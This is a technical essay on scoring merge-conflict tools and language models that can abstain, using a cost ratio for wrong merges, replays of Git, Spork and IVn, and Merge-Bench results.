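Accuracy, precision, coverage, c@1 and effective reliability require only the three counts, because each measures a tool's performance at one operating point. AURC and AUGRC evaluate the confidence ranking together with the underlying model's accuracy. They require a confidence score and a graded resolution for every conflict, even where the tool would have withheld its resolution. A decision curve requires the same data, and its scores must be probabilities.

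### The case against binary grading

Accuracy always favours a guess over a blank, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* partly attributes the persistence of false answers to the use of accuracy on leaderboards. Developers use such scores to select data, training methods and finished models, so they tend to choose models that guess. The paper argues that adding one more test for false statements would change little, because the established benchmarks would outweigh it.

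Finer scales can have the same fault. Kalai and colleagues point out that the WildBench benchmark, which uses language models to grade replies out of ten, may give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, but give a fair answer with invented facts a 5 or 6.

Their main example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left the rest blank. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it has the higher net benefit only if λ is below 0.08. At λ = 1, o4-mini scores about −56 and GPT-5-mini about −5, so even GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than if it had left every question blank.

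The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question by giving the model a confidence target t and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties and told candidates about them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends adding these targets to established benchmarks and names SWE-bench as a candidate. When the prompt states the penalty for errors, the same model can guess if there is no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high. Otherwise it must use one level of caution throughout, and no imperfect model can be best for every penalty. An evaluator can test whether a model adjusts this way by repeating the questions at several targets and comparing the correct and wrong answers.

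GPT-5-mini did adjust in one such test. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit, its blanks fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, so its original rate of blanks was better for any λ above about 0.1.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule affects which safeguards look worth adopting. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. When the prompt stated the scoring rule for λ = 1, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The models also gained slightly when the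 prompt said that errors carried no penalty. In that condition, however, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a step that picks the better of the two answers, so the gain is not evidence for abstaining.

### Replies to the proposal

In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce false answers but objects that they would worsen the user's experience. Xing argues that companies selling to consumers have little incentive to change, because people want a confident answer to every question and estimating confidence takes more computation than guessing.

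The SimpleQA experiment partly supports the objection about extra computation, because its safeguard needed two answers and a third call to compare them. The objection about users concerns the value of an abstention. If people dislike "I don't know", abstaining is worth less than zero and the break-even confidence falls, but a wrong answer can still be worse than abstaining. This objection is weaker for merges, because developers already expect Git to leave some conflicts to them.

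Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to their own work. Users rarely state a confidence target, so a test without one is closer to normal use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and withheld also leaves no place for a hedged answer, and using the same penalty for every error does not account for how serious each one is, which matters a great deal for code.

How well models can follow a stated target is also uncertain. The 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested barely reacted to the penalty. The four models tested on SimpleQA abstained more as the target rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Training may help, although *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets. The paper proposes a new method.

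At least one public leaderboard already penalizes wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is net benefit at λ = 1. It also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. The website Live in the Future reported that when GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy recorded on the test until then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%.

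That rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The two figures imply that GPT-5.5 gives roughly 57 correct answers, 38 wrong answers and 5 blanks per 100 questions, which would score about +19 at λ = 1 and −19 at λ = 2. These counts are almost the same as those of tool A, whose hallucination rate would be 35/40, or 88%.

### How to raise a score without improving the tool

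B's developer can raise its accuracy by making it guess on the 40 conflicts it now leaves alone. If one guess in ten is right, accuracy rises from 45% to 49%, but B also makes 36 more wrong merges. Precision, by contrast, can rise when a model answers less often. If C withheld every merge except the one it had the most confidence in, and that merge was correct, its precision would be 100%.

Guessing raises a c@1 score most when a tool is weak. If C guessed on its 89 remaining conflicts and got a fifth of them right, its score would rise from 0.19 to 0.28, but it would also produce about 71 more wrong merges.

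Studies of refusal sometimes use precision and recall in another sense, to measure how well a model chooses which tasks to refuse. Recall is then the share of hopeless tasks that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that were justified. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on recall, so *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids recall as a main measure. It reports precision, along with a score that combines precision and recall. Precision alone would be no more reliable than recall alone, since a model could score 100% by refusing one plainly impossible task and attempting all the others.

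Measures of confidence can also be misleading. Adding impossible conflicts to a test, on which the model fails with low confidence, raises the chance that a correct merge ranks above a wrong one in confidence, though the model is no better at merging. Kalai and colleagues note that calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success, is zero for a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

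The weakness of net benefit is that developers can choose the λ that favors their own tool. A's developer could publish results at λ = 0.5, where A scores 42.5, B 37.5 and C 9.5. B's developer would prefer λ = 2, and C's would prefer λ = 5. All three could truthfully claim first place. Less obviously, a developer could try many confidence thresholds on the test conflicts and report the best result, which would rely on a choice of threshold that could not have been made in advance.

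### What a report should contain

A report should give the number of correct, wrong and withheld edits, and list crashes separately from deliberate abstentions. Readers can then calculate any single-setting score from these counts. Precision, coverage and the total number of conflicts together provide the same information. For example, B attempted 60 merges with 75% precision, so 45 were correct. Accuracy alone does not show how many of the remaining edits were wrong rather than withheld.

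The report should also show net benefit over a range of λ, with zero marked as the result of leaving every conflict alone. The evaluators should choose the range before they see any results and explain why it suits the intended users. If the tool's threshold is adjustable, they should set it for each λ using a separate group of conflicts. Where the harm from an error is uncertain, the range has to be wide, and the evaluators should report where the ranking changes. The results also need a margin of error, especially for a tool that seldom acts. If one of C's ten correct merges had been wrong, its break-even λ would have been 4.5 instead of 10.

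## Studies of what a wrong merge or patch costs developers

Which of the three merge tools in the last section is best depends on λ, so a team needs at least a rough estimate of its own λ. Schesch and colleagues expect a wrong merge to cost far more than an unresolved conflict, but they left measuring this to future work, and nobody seems to have done it since. The nearest evidence comes from studies of conflicts that people resolved by hand, merges that broke the build or the tests, and patches that developers had to judge or repair. Few of these studies compare the same piece of code under two outcomes, which is necessary to estimate a ratio.

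### The cost of leaving a conflict to a person

A correct merge can save at most the time a developer would spend resolving the conflict by hand, so λ depends heavily on that time. *WizardMerge* (2024) measured it to the minute in 277 merge scenarios, once with ordinary Git and once with a tool that shows how the conflicting pieces depend on one another and suggests an order for resolving them. The tool shortened the work in 135 scenarios and lengthened it in 18. Timing stopped at 70 minutes, so the hardest merges have no exact figure. A person resolved the conflicts both times, so the experiment is evidence only about how much time an unresolved conflict takes and how much a more helpful abstention can reduce it.

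The time a developer spends resolving a conflict doesn't include its effect on the rest of the team. For *The life-cycle of merge conflicts*, Nelson, Brindescu and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten developers and surveyed 264 more. In one of the two surveys, 56% of respondents had put off a conflict at least once. Of the 46 who described the consequences, 15 said development had to stop while the team dealt with the conflict, and nine said the conflict had grown more complex. One participant wrote that untangling can take "days instead of minutes". These are recollections, not measured times, but they suggest that the average time a team loses to an unresolved conflict depends a good deal on the few that nobody deals with promptly.

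Developers also get merges wrong. In the same survey, 43 of 89 developers said their first attempt at a resolution fails at least occasionally. Some of those failures presumably go unnoticed. When a tool abstains and leaves the conflict to a developer, the harm from such failures counts against abstention.

In *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (2019), Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues looked for such failures. They repeated 36,122 merges from 143 open-source Java projects, found that 6,979 of them conflicted, and checked whether later bug fixes touched the affected lines. The odds of a later fix were 2.38 times as high for code from a conflicting merge as for code from a clean one. Among the conflicts, the odds were 26.81 times as high when the conflict involved the program's logic as when the two sides differed only in formatting, comments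 or other trivial details.

Git had left every one of these conflicts to a person, so the sample contains no automated resolutions to compare with, and 26.81 can't be read as the harm done by a bad merge. Code that several people are changing at once may well be buggier however they combine it, and Brindescu and colleagues accept that some of the bugs were probably there before the merge. They also identified bugs loosely, with a classifier that sorted commits by the words in their messages and counted words such as "cleanup", "optimize" and "simplify" as signs of a fix. It found only 43% of the fixes that people had labelled. A change to whitespace gives later developers little to fix or simplify, which would widen the gap by itself. The study shows only a correlation, for conflicts that Git left to people, but it gives some reason to doubt that handing a conflict to a person ends the risk.

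### How long broken merges last

In *Cassandra*, Kasi and Sarma (2013) compared wrong merges with unresolved conflicts. They replayed the history of four open-source projects, merging the developers' changes in their original order. Where Git reported no conflict, they built the program, and if the build succeeded, they ran the tests. A wrong merge is one that Git completed but that failed to build or failed a test. They counted the days until a working version appeared again in the history.

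| Project | Median days, merge conflict | Median days, build failure | Median days, test failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perl | 10 | 0.75 | 14 |
| Storm | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Jenkins | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voldemort | 4 | 0.75 | 4 |

The median test failure lasted 1.4 times as long as the median conflict in Perl, 1.5 times as long in Storm, equally long in Voldemort and half as long in Jenkins. The median build failure was shorter than the median conflict in every project except Storm, where it lasted four times as long. If duration in days measured the burden on developers, λ would be 3 for Storm's build failures and no more than 0.5 in any other case. Those values are far from the large ratio that Schesch and colleagues expect.

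Days are a poor measure of effort, though. A conflict that waits a week for ten minutes of work counts as a week. Kasi and Sarma assumed that all the commits between a problem and its fix went towards fixing it, and they note that this may overstate the effort. More seriously, the sample leaves out wrong merges that neither broke the build nor failed a test, which are the main reason to fear wrong merges. The conflicts and the failures also came from different merges, so a difference between them could reflect the code rather than the outcome. The figures still suggest that a wrong merge may be no worse than a conflict when the build or the tests catch it.

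### Correct and wrong patches for the same bug

The best comparison of outcomes comes from a study of bug fixing, *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024). In it, 40 students with a median of six years' programming experience each worked on four bugs from a set of nine. For each bug, the student received one of four things at random: no suggested fix, a correct fix from an automated repair tool, a correct fix from the project's developers, or a wrong fix from a repair tool. The wrong fixes passed all of the project's tests. The students knew that a suggestion might not help, and had about 30 minutes per bug.

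| Suggested fix | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passes the tests | Patch that fails the tests | No patch | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 24.9 |
| Wrong | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 23.5 |
| Correct, from either source | 83 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 18.1 |

The last row adds up to 89 rather than 80 because one bug's two correct fixes were identical, so its nine sessions count twice.

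A correct suggestion saved about seven minutes. A wrong one added no measurable time, so λ in minutes would be roughly zero. But 27 of 40 students submitted a patch with a hidden fault when given a wrong suggestion, compared with 6 of 40 without any suggestion. Timing ended before anyone had to deal with those faults.

The counts allow a rough estimate of λ, which depends on how much harm a hidden fault does. If a patch with a hidden fault is no worse than no patch, only correct patches matter. Their share was 37.5% without a suggestion, 20% with a wrong one and 93% with a correct one, so λ is about 0.3. If a hidden fault does as much harm as a correct patch does good, λ is about 1.1. If it does ten times as much harm, λ is only about 3.4, because students without a suggestion sometimes introduced hidden faults too, and a correct suggestion prevented most of those.

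This λ applies to a suggestion that a person considers before using it. A tool that writes its merge straight into the file removes that step, so its λ is probably higher. The bugs were also small enough to fix in half an hour, and the students did not maintain the code. But the study compares different suggestions for the same bug, while none of the merge studies compares a correct and a wrong result for the same merge.

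Later work on AI-written patches mostly measures one side of the ratio. In *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation group METR reviewed 15 pull requests from a coding agent and estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one fit to merge. The average was 26 minutes for those that passed the project's tests, and none of these needed less than 15. The original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the same changes, so an edit that a test-based benchmark would count as correct still left a third of the work. That lowers the gain from a correct edit, which raises λ. It also means a flawed patch can be worth having if the developer knows it is flawed, since repairing it may take less time than starting again. The sample is tiny, the repair times are estimates, and agents have improved a great deal since.

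Epoch AI (2026) measures only the gain, but on a larger sample. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged pull requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of contributor-days, the estimates for one person's output totaled more than 24 hours. The time saved is smaller than these estimates because contributors also spent time directing and checking their tools. The sample also excludes all pull requests that the project rejected.

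### What moves the ratio

Test coverage helps determine how many wrong merges are caught early, when they take less work to fix. Coverage averaged 53% in the Java projects that Schesch and colleagues studied, but a quarter of the projects had 28% or less, and a quarter had 77% or more. A team at the low end will probably have a higher λ with the same tool. Coverage is only a rough guide, since a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

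The most important factor for errors that get past the tests is how long they stay hidden. In *Early detection of collaboration conflicts and risks* (2013), Brun, Holmes and colleagues describe early fixes as generally easier and cheaper, because the problem has not yet spread through the code and the developers still remember their changes. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a measured result. Delay also makes unresolved conflicts harder to fix, as the developers who postponed them found, but those conflicts remain visible.

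Human reviewers can catch what the tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of well-known projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style rather than behaviour. The maintainers were also inconsistent, or at least strict, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had in fact merged. The students in the repair experiment were much easier to mislead, and Eladawy and colleagues found no sign that the more experienced students were better at spotting a wrong fix. The maintainers may have done better because they know the code, or because they had to judge a patch rather than produce one. Merges often get no such review. Of the 89 developers Nelson and colleagues asked, only 38 listed approval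 in code review as a sign of a successful resolution, while 66 listed code that looks correct.

The cost of a wrong merge or patch also depends on what the code does. A fault in a payment system can cost customers far more than it costs the developers who repair it, and none of these studies includes that loss. For critical code, a λ calculated from developers' time is therefore a lower bound.

The ratio k also depends on the tool. Schesch and colleagues point out that both costs in k are averages, and that tools probably do best on merges that people find easy. If a tool resolves the easy conflicts and leaves the hard ones, the ones it leaves take longer on average to resolve by hand. A team that timed only the conflicts the tool left would overestimate how much time a correct merge saves and set λ too low.

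### Two hypothetical cases in minutes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conflict takes 20 minutes to resolve by hand and a correct automatic merge takes the developer no time. A wrong merge might cause a test to fail soon afterward, or the fault might reach customers three weeks later.

| Minutes of developer time | Caught by a test | Found in production |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the failure to the merge | 8 | 150 |
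| Undoing the merge and reworking later changes | 2 | 30 |
| Resolving the conflict by hand after all | 20 | 20 |
| Emergency review and release | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 240 |
| k (total ÷ 20) | 1.5 | 12 |
| λ | 0.5 | 11 |
| Break-even confidence | 33% | 92% |

A wrong merge can justify a threshold of 33% or 92%, depending on when somebody notices it. Nobody knows that in advance, so the tool has to use the average λ. If tests catch 80% of wrong merges and the rest reach production, the average λ is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 11 = 2.6 and the threshold is 72%. If tests catch only half, the average λ is 5.75 and the threshold is 85%.

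Harder conflicts can have a lower λ. If resolving the conflict by hand took two hours instead of 20 minutes, and the other entries stayed the same, the production failure would take 340 minutes, compared with 120 for an abstention. λ would fall from 11 to 1.8 because each correct merge would save six times as much time. The model would probably also be wrong more often on such conflicts, so the lower threshold does not mean it should attempt more of them.

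### An experiment to measure λ

A laboratory version could closely follow the study by Eladawy and colleagues. Researchers would collect past conflicts for which they had both a correct merge and a wrong one produced by a real tool. They would give the same conflict to different developers either correctly merged, wrongly merged or with its conflict markers still in place. Each developer would then carry out a further task in the same code, without knowing of the other versions. A session of an hour or two would be too short to measure how much extra work a fault causes after three weeks.

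A field experiment could do this without planted errors. A team that already uses a merge tool would have it prepare and store a resolution for every conflict. A random draw would then decide whether the tool applied the resolution or left the conflict markers in place. For the next six months, the team would record all the time people spent on each merge, including review and incident handling. Graders would then judge all the stored resolutions without knowing which ones the tool had applied. They would have to ignore faults discovered only through use, since those could appear only where the tool had applied its resolution.

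Every conflict then has a known proposal, right or wrong, which the tool either applies or withholds at random. The harm is the extra time developers spend when the tool applies a wrong proposal rather than withholding it. The gain is the time they save when it applies a correct one. λ is the average harm divided by the average gain. Both averages include the mistakes people make when they resolve conflicts themselves, which a comparison with a perfect manual merge would miss.

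The experiment would have to be large. If one proposal in ten is wrong, 4,000 conflicts yield about 200 wrong merges that the tool applied. If ten of those reached production and the rest failed a test, at the costs in the table, λ would be about 1, but it would rise to about 2 if one of the ten took the team 70 hours to fix.

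## Replays of past merges with rule-based tools

Nobody has measured λ for merges, but researchers can count how often a tool is right, wrong or abstains without choosing a value for λ. They take merges from a project's history, set aside the developers' result, run the tool on the same two branches and judge the output. Schesch and colleagues did this for Git and several tools that use fixed rules instead of a language model, and ranked the tools by how much harm their errors would do at different values of k.

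### Tests as the judge of 5,983 merges

Schesch and colleagues started with 42,092 Java repositories and kept the projects whose latest version passed its tests within 30 minutes. From these, they selected merges that changed Java code and whose two parents (the versions to combine) both passed the tests. This left 6,045 merges from 1,120 projects, and the results tables cover 5,983 of them. About 41% of the merges came from side branches, including deleted ones that GitHub still had on record. Earlier evaluations had used only main branches, where merging is easier. Git got 53% of the main-branch merges right but only 35% of the side-branch merges.

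Each parent branch must pass its tests alone, so if the merged program fails, the merge almost certainly caused the failure. The researchers examined hundreds of merges by hand and found no exceptions.

A merge with any conflict left in it counted as unhandled. Any other merge counted as wrong if it failed to compile or failed one of the project's tests. Uncaught exceptions and timeouts also counted as wrong, and the tables don't list them separately, although a crash is much easier to notice than a bad merge.

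Some merges contain both a conflict and an error, for example when Git leaves a conflict in one file and silently breaks a function call in another. To find such cases, the researchers ran a second tool, IVn, on every unhandled merge. IVn resolves only a few simple kinds of conflict, and in their manual checks it never caused a test failure. If IVn resolved all the remaining conflicts and the program still failed its tests, they reclassified the merge as wrong.

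This check works only when IVn can finish the merge. If Git breaks a call and also leaves a hard conflict, its merge still counts as unhandled. If another tool makes the same mistake but resolves the hard conflict correctly, its merge counts as wrong. The counts therefore somewhat favor tools that leave more conflicts unresolved.

### Effort reduction

The study scores each tool by the share of manual work it saves:

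effort reduction = 1 − (unhandled + k × wrong) / merges

Git's default left 3,078 merges unhandled and got 157 wrong. At k = 3, that equals the work of 3,078 + 3 × 157 = 3,549 manual merges, 41% less than the 5,983 needed without a tool. Spork, a tool for Java that compares programs as syntax trees instead of lines, left 2,080 unhandled but got 643 wrong. That equals 2,080 + 3 × 643 = 4,009 manual merges, 33% less than without a tool.

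| | Git's default | Spork | IntelliMerge | IVn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,748 | 3,260 | 1,434 | 3,011 |
| Unhandled | 3,078 | 2,080 | 1,582 | 2,803 |
| Wrong | 157 | 643 | 2,967 | 169 |
| Effort reduction, k = 1 | 46% | 54% | 24% | 50% |
| Effort reduction, k = 2 | 43% | 44% | −26% | 48% |
| Effort reduction, k = 3 | 41% | 33% | −75% | 45% |
| Effort reduction, k = 6 | 33% | 1% | −224% | 36% |
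| k at which the saving is zero | 18.5 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 18.8 |

Spork is the best of the four tools if a wrong merge is no worse than an unhandled one. It leaves 998 fewer merges unhandled than Git but gets 486 more wrong, so the two tools are equally good when a wrong merge is about 2.05 times as bad as an unhandled one (k = 998/486). Above that ratio, Spork ranks below every other tool in the study except IntelliMerge. Above 6.1, it is worse than merging everything by hand.

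Spork's crossover with Git at k = 2.05 is more useful than its crossover with manual merging at k = 6.1. Manual merging is an artificial baseline because the formula counts every merge as a conflict, even when the two branches never touched the same lines. The crossover with manual merging also depends on how many easy merges the sample contains. With 6,000 more merges that every tool gets right, it would move to k = 15.4, while the crossover with Git would stay at 2.05.

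### Why the tool with the most correct merges ranks so low

Spork was correct on 84% of the 3,903 merges it completed, but Git can complete many of those too, so a team that already has Git gains only from the difference. Spork completed 998 more merges than Git, a net increase of 512 correct merges and 486 wrong ones. The additional merges were therefore right only 51% of the time, below the break-even confidence of 67% at k = 3 (λ = 2).

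IVn completed 275 more merges than Git, with 263 more correct and 12 more wrong, a success rate of 96% on the additional merges. It runs Git first and then resolves only conflicts in import statements and version numbers. Import statements, the lines that list the other code a file uses, appeared in 93% of the merges, so even a narrow rule for them was often useful. For version numbers, IVn takes the larger of the two new numbers. Spork resolves far more kinds of conflict, yet IVn has the higher score for any k above about 1.5.

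IVn had some advantages in this comparison. Schesch and colleagues wrote it themselves, and they designed its version-number rule after studying common failures of merge tools. IVn's 12 additional errors are puzzling because IVn starts from Git's output. Under the reclassification rule, an error that appears once IVn has cleared the conflicts should also count against Git.

Spork's errors come partly from the way structured merging works. *The Impact of Structure on Software Merging*, by Cavalcanti, Borba and colleagues, gives an example of a line that stores a value in a table under a key. One developer changes the key and the other changes the value. A line-based tool reports a conflict because both edits are on the same line. A structured tool combines the edits because they are in different parts of the syntax tree, so the program stores the new value under the new key. The first developer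 expected the old value under the new key, and the second expected the new value under the old key. The same merge would have been correct if the first developer had moved the key into a variable without changing it. The tool can't distinguish the two cases because the edits are in the same positions in the tree.

Other errors are specific to Spork. *LastMerge* (Duarte, Borba and Cavalcanti, 2025) describes a merge in which one branch deleted a variable while the other changed its type and added a new use of it. Spork kept the deletion and silently dropped the type change, but it also kept the new use, so the program did not compile. Mergiraf, a newer tool based on the same algorithm, checks for edits to deleted code and reports a conflict when it finds them.

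Schesch and colleagues also found Spork omitting method bodies and producing code that could not compile. They spent more than a person-month trying to fix it but did not fully succeed. They suspect that a better implementation of its algorithm could be very effective. The low ranking therefore applies to Spork as it was in 2024, and much less clearly to structured merging in general.

IntelliMerge tries to recognise refactorings, such as renamed functions, before it merges. Its developers reported 58.9% fewer conflicting blocks than Git, but they did not count wrong merges, and they tested only merges that involved refactoring and that Git had failed to complete. On the broader sample, half of all its merges were wrong. In slides for a talk on the study, Schesch and colleagues call the implementation buggy and non-deterministic. A tool can always reduce conflicts by merging changes it should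 have left unmerged, so fewer conflicts are weak evidence of quality.

### Other replays on the same scale

Most other replays report false conflicts, which the tool could safely have resolved, and missed conflicts, which are wrong merges, but don't weigh the two against each other. In 2019, Cavalcanti and colleagues replayed 43,509 Java merges with a structured tool and a semistructured one, which uses a tree for classes and methods but treats the code inside each method as lines of text. The semistructured tool had false conflicts in 36 merges and missed conflicts in 5, while the structured tool had false conflicts in 4 and missed conflicts in 39. The researchers suggested weighting the errors using data on how long developers take to find and resolve each kind.

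The counts are enough to find the crossover even without such data. The structured tool made 32 more correct merges than the semistructured one and 34 more wrong ones, so it is better only if k is below 1 + 32/34, or 1.94. This is close to the crossover between Git and Spork. The sample is small because the researchers had to discard 169 of the 253 merges on which the tools disagreed. The builds for those merges failed for unrelated reasons, such as missing dependencies.

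The same calculation works for later studies. Duarte and colleagues compared Spork with Mergiraf on 5,229 of the merges Schesch and colleagues had collected. In *MergirafSemi*, Lopes, Accioly and colleagues (2026) replayed 21,615 merges in Java, JavaScript, Python, Go and Rust. They compared a semistructured version of Mergiraf with both the original Mergiraf and ordinary line-based merging.

Mori and Hashimoto (2026), in *On the Correctness of Software Merge*, used a formal criterion instead of tests to judge 43,774 merges of single Java files. They count a merged file as correct if it follows the grammar of the language and contains all the edits from both branches and no others.

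| Study | Cautious tool | Bolder tool | More correct | More wrong | Bolder tool is better if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schesch and colleagues | Git | Spork | 512 | 486 | 2.05 |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | Semistructured | Structured | 32 | 34 | 1.9 |
| Duarte and colleagues | Mergiraf | Spork | 140 | 45 | 4.1 |
| Lopes and colleagues | Semistructured Mergiraf | Mergiraf | about 600 | 273 | 3.2 |
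| Lopes and colleagues | Line-based | Semistructured Mergiraf | 165 | 792 | 1.2 |
| Mori and Hashimoto | Git | Spork | 6,082 | 1,746 | 4.5 |

In every comparison, the tool that completed more merges made both more correct merges and more wrong ones, so which tool is better depends on k. The crossover values of k range from 1.2 to 4.5. The lowest comes from a tool that substantially reduces false conflicts compared with line-based merging, as its developers emphasise. But where it completed a merge that the line-based tool had left unresolved, the result was wrong in 862 (79%) of the 1,096 cases that the study classified. Lopes and colleagues checked build logs and parent versions to exclude failures unrelated to the merge, but they describe the process as heuristic, so the 862 may still include some.

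The two comparisons of Git with Spork differ mainly in what they count as an error. In the earlier example of a renamed function, Git merges the new name with a call to the old one. This merge is correct under the formal criterion because it contains every edit and follows the grammar, although the program fails when it reaches the call. Under this criterion, Git had only 40 wrong merges among the 31,533 files it completed. The criterion is better at finding lost edits, which tests can miss. On a separate set of 2,459 merges with refactoring, Spork completed 1,309, of which 1,063 were correct by the same criterion. Mori and Hashimoto's own tool, d3j, completed 1,150, all of them correct. However, they built d3j around that criterion, so its perfect record is not independent evidence.

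In *Leveraging Structure in Software Merge*, Seibt, Heck and colleagues were less pessimistic about errors from structured merging. They replayed 7,727 merges from ten Java projects, also using tests to judge the results. Structured merging caused more failures, but they considered the increase small enough to accept in practice. An increase that is small relative to all merges can still be large relative to the number of conflicts avoided. Structured merging reduced the share of merges with conflicts from 6.6% to 5.3%, or by about 90 merges. If 45 of those had turned into wrong merges, that would be only 0.6% of the whole sample but half of the gain, and the crossover would be at k = 2.

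### Errors that the tests miss

Test coverage averaged only 53%, so some of the merges that Schesch and colleagues counted as correct are probably wrong. If the tests caught only half of each tool's wrong merges, Git would have 314 wrong merges and Spork 1,286, and the crossover would fall from 2.05 to 1.03. Spork would then be worse than Git for almost any plausible penalty for a wrong merge. The true share of missed errors is unknown and may differ between the tools.

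The errors missing from the study's tables also affect which value of k a team should use. The project's own tests can detect every wrong merge in the tables, so a developer who runs them would probably find it early. Errors that the tests miss do more harm, but the formula counts them as correct merges. A team that uses a high k because it fears hidden faults would therefore penalize only the errors that the tests can detect.

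A score could count errors that the tests catch separately from hidden ones. Suppose a caught error counts as 1.5 unhandled merges and a hidden error as 12. On the errors that the study counted, Spork then beats Git by the equivalent of 269 unhandled merges. It would lose that lead if its 3,260 apparently correct merges contained 23 more hidden errors than Git's 2,748.

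## Language models tested on past merge conflicts

A rule-based merge tool abstains when none of its rules fits the conflict. A language model can write some merge for almost any conflict, so whether it abstains depends on its prompt and its training. In *Merge-Bench*, Schesch and Ernst gave models the option of returning a conflict unchanged and compared every other answer with the merge the project's developers had committed. The results can be counted in the same three categories as the replays of Git and Spork, but the benchmark uses single hunks and runs no tests.

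### The data and the prompt

*Merge-Bench* contains 7,938 hunks from 1,439 public repositories in 11 programming languages. Each language has between 574 hunks (PHP) and 806 (Java). Schesch and Ernst found them by searching up to 1,000 branches per repository, including deleted ones, and repeating each merge with Git. They labelled nothing by hand, so the same scripts could build a much larger set.

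The filters removed many of the harder conflicts. Schesch and Ernst dropped a hunk if either version, the ancestor or the developers' resolution was longer than 20 lines, or if the whole conflict exceeded 512 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). They also dropped hunks whose resolution was longer than both versions and the ancestor combined, because somebody had probably written new code there. They accept that the size limit may make the models look better than they would on merges in general. Memorization could also help the models, because commercial models have almost certainly trained on the resolutions, which appear in the repositories even though the conflicts do not appear there as text.

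For each hunk, the model is given up to 20 lines of code before and after it and nothing else from the project. The prompt instructs the model to consider the intent of both conflicting changes and to abstain if unsure. It does not specify how harmful a wrong merge would be, so the confidence threshold for answering is left to each model.

These are the results for six of the 18 models on the Java hunks. An answer is correct if it matches the developers' text, ignoring comments and extra spacing. All six models are from 2025. Schesch and Ernst trained one of them, LLMergeJ, specifically for Java conflicts.

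| Model | Correct | Different code | Left unresolved | Correct among attempts | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 34.1% | 3.4% | 65% | 1.83 |
| LLMergeJ | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% | 62% | 1.66 |
| o3 Pro | 54.3% | 35.1% | 10.6% | 61% | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% | 65% | 1.86 |
| Grok 4 | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% | 69% | 2.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.1% | 4.7% | 86.1% | 66% | 1.94 |

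The models abstained at very different rates, but their attempts succeeded about equally often. Grok 4 abstained on 42% of the hunks and Gemini on 3%, yet Grok 4's attempts were right only four percentage points more often. Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model, was about as reliable as Gemini on the hunks it attempted, perhaps because it attempted so few.

### Do the models help if a wrong merge is twice as bad?

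Schesch and Ernst remark that all of the models have negative benefit for a programmer if a bad resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good (λ = 2). Their Java figures contain one exception, Grok 4, which scores 39.7 − 2 × 17.9 = +3.9 points per 100 hunks. The other 17 models score below zero, and the highest of them is Qwen3 8B at −0.3.

The remark is true for Java if only exact, character-for-character matches count as correct and the number of wrong answers stays the same. Grok 4 has 33.4% exact matches, which gives −2.4. Schesch and Ernst may have calculated it this way, but then an answer that differs only in a comment or a space counts as neither right nor wrong.

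The exception is also too small to rely on. Grok 4's score on 806 hunks has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the hunks come from only 44 repositories. These data don't show whether a Java team at λ = 2 would do better with Grok 4 than by resolving everything by hand.

Across all 11 languages the remark holds for every model that Schesch and Ernst list.

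| Model | Correct | Different code | Left unresolved | Break-even cost ratio | Net benefit, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% | 1.25 | −31.6 |
| o3 Pro | 45.1% | 40.9% | 14.1% | 1.10 | −36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% | 1.30 | −24.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.5% | 26.3% | 36.9% | 1.39 | −16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 20.9% | 47.3% | 1.52 | −10.1 |
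| Qwen3 235B | 30.6% | 32.0% | 37.3% | 0.96 | −33.4 |

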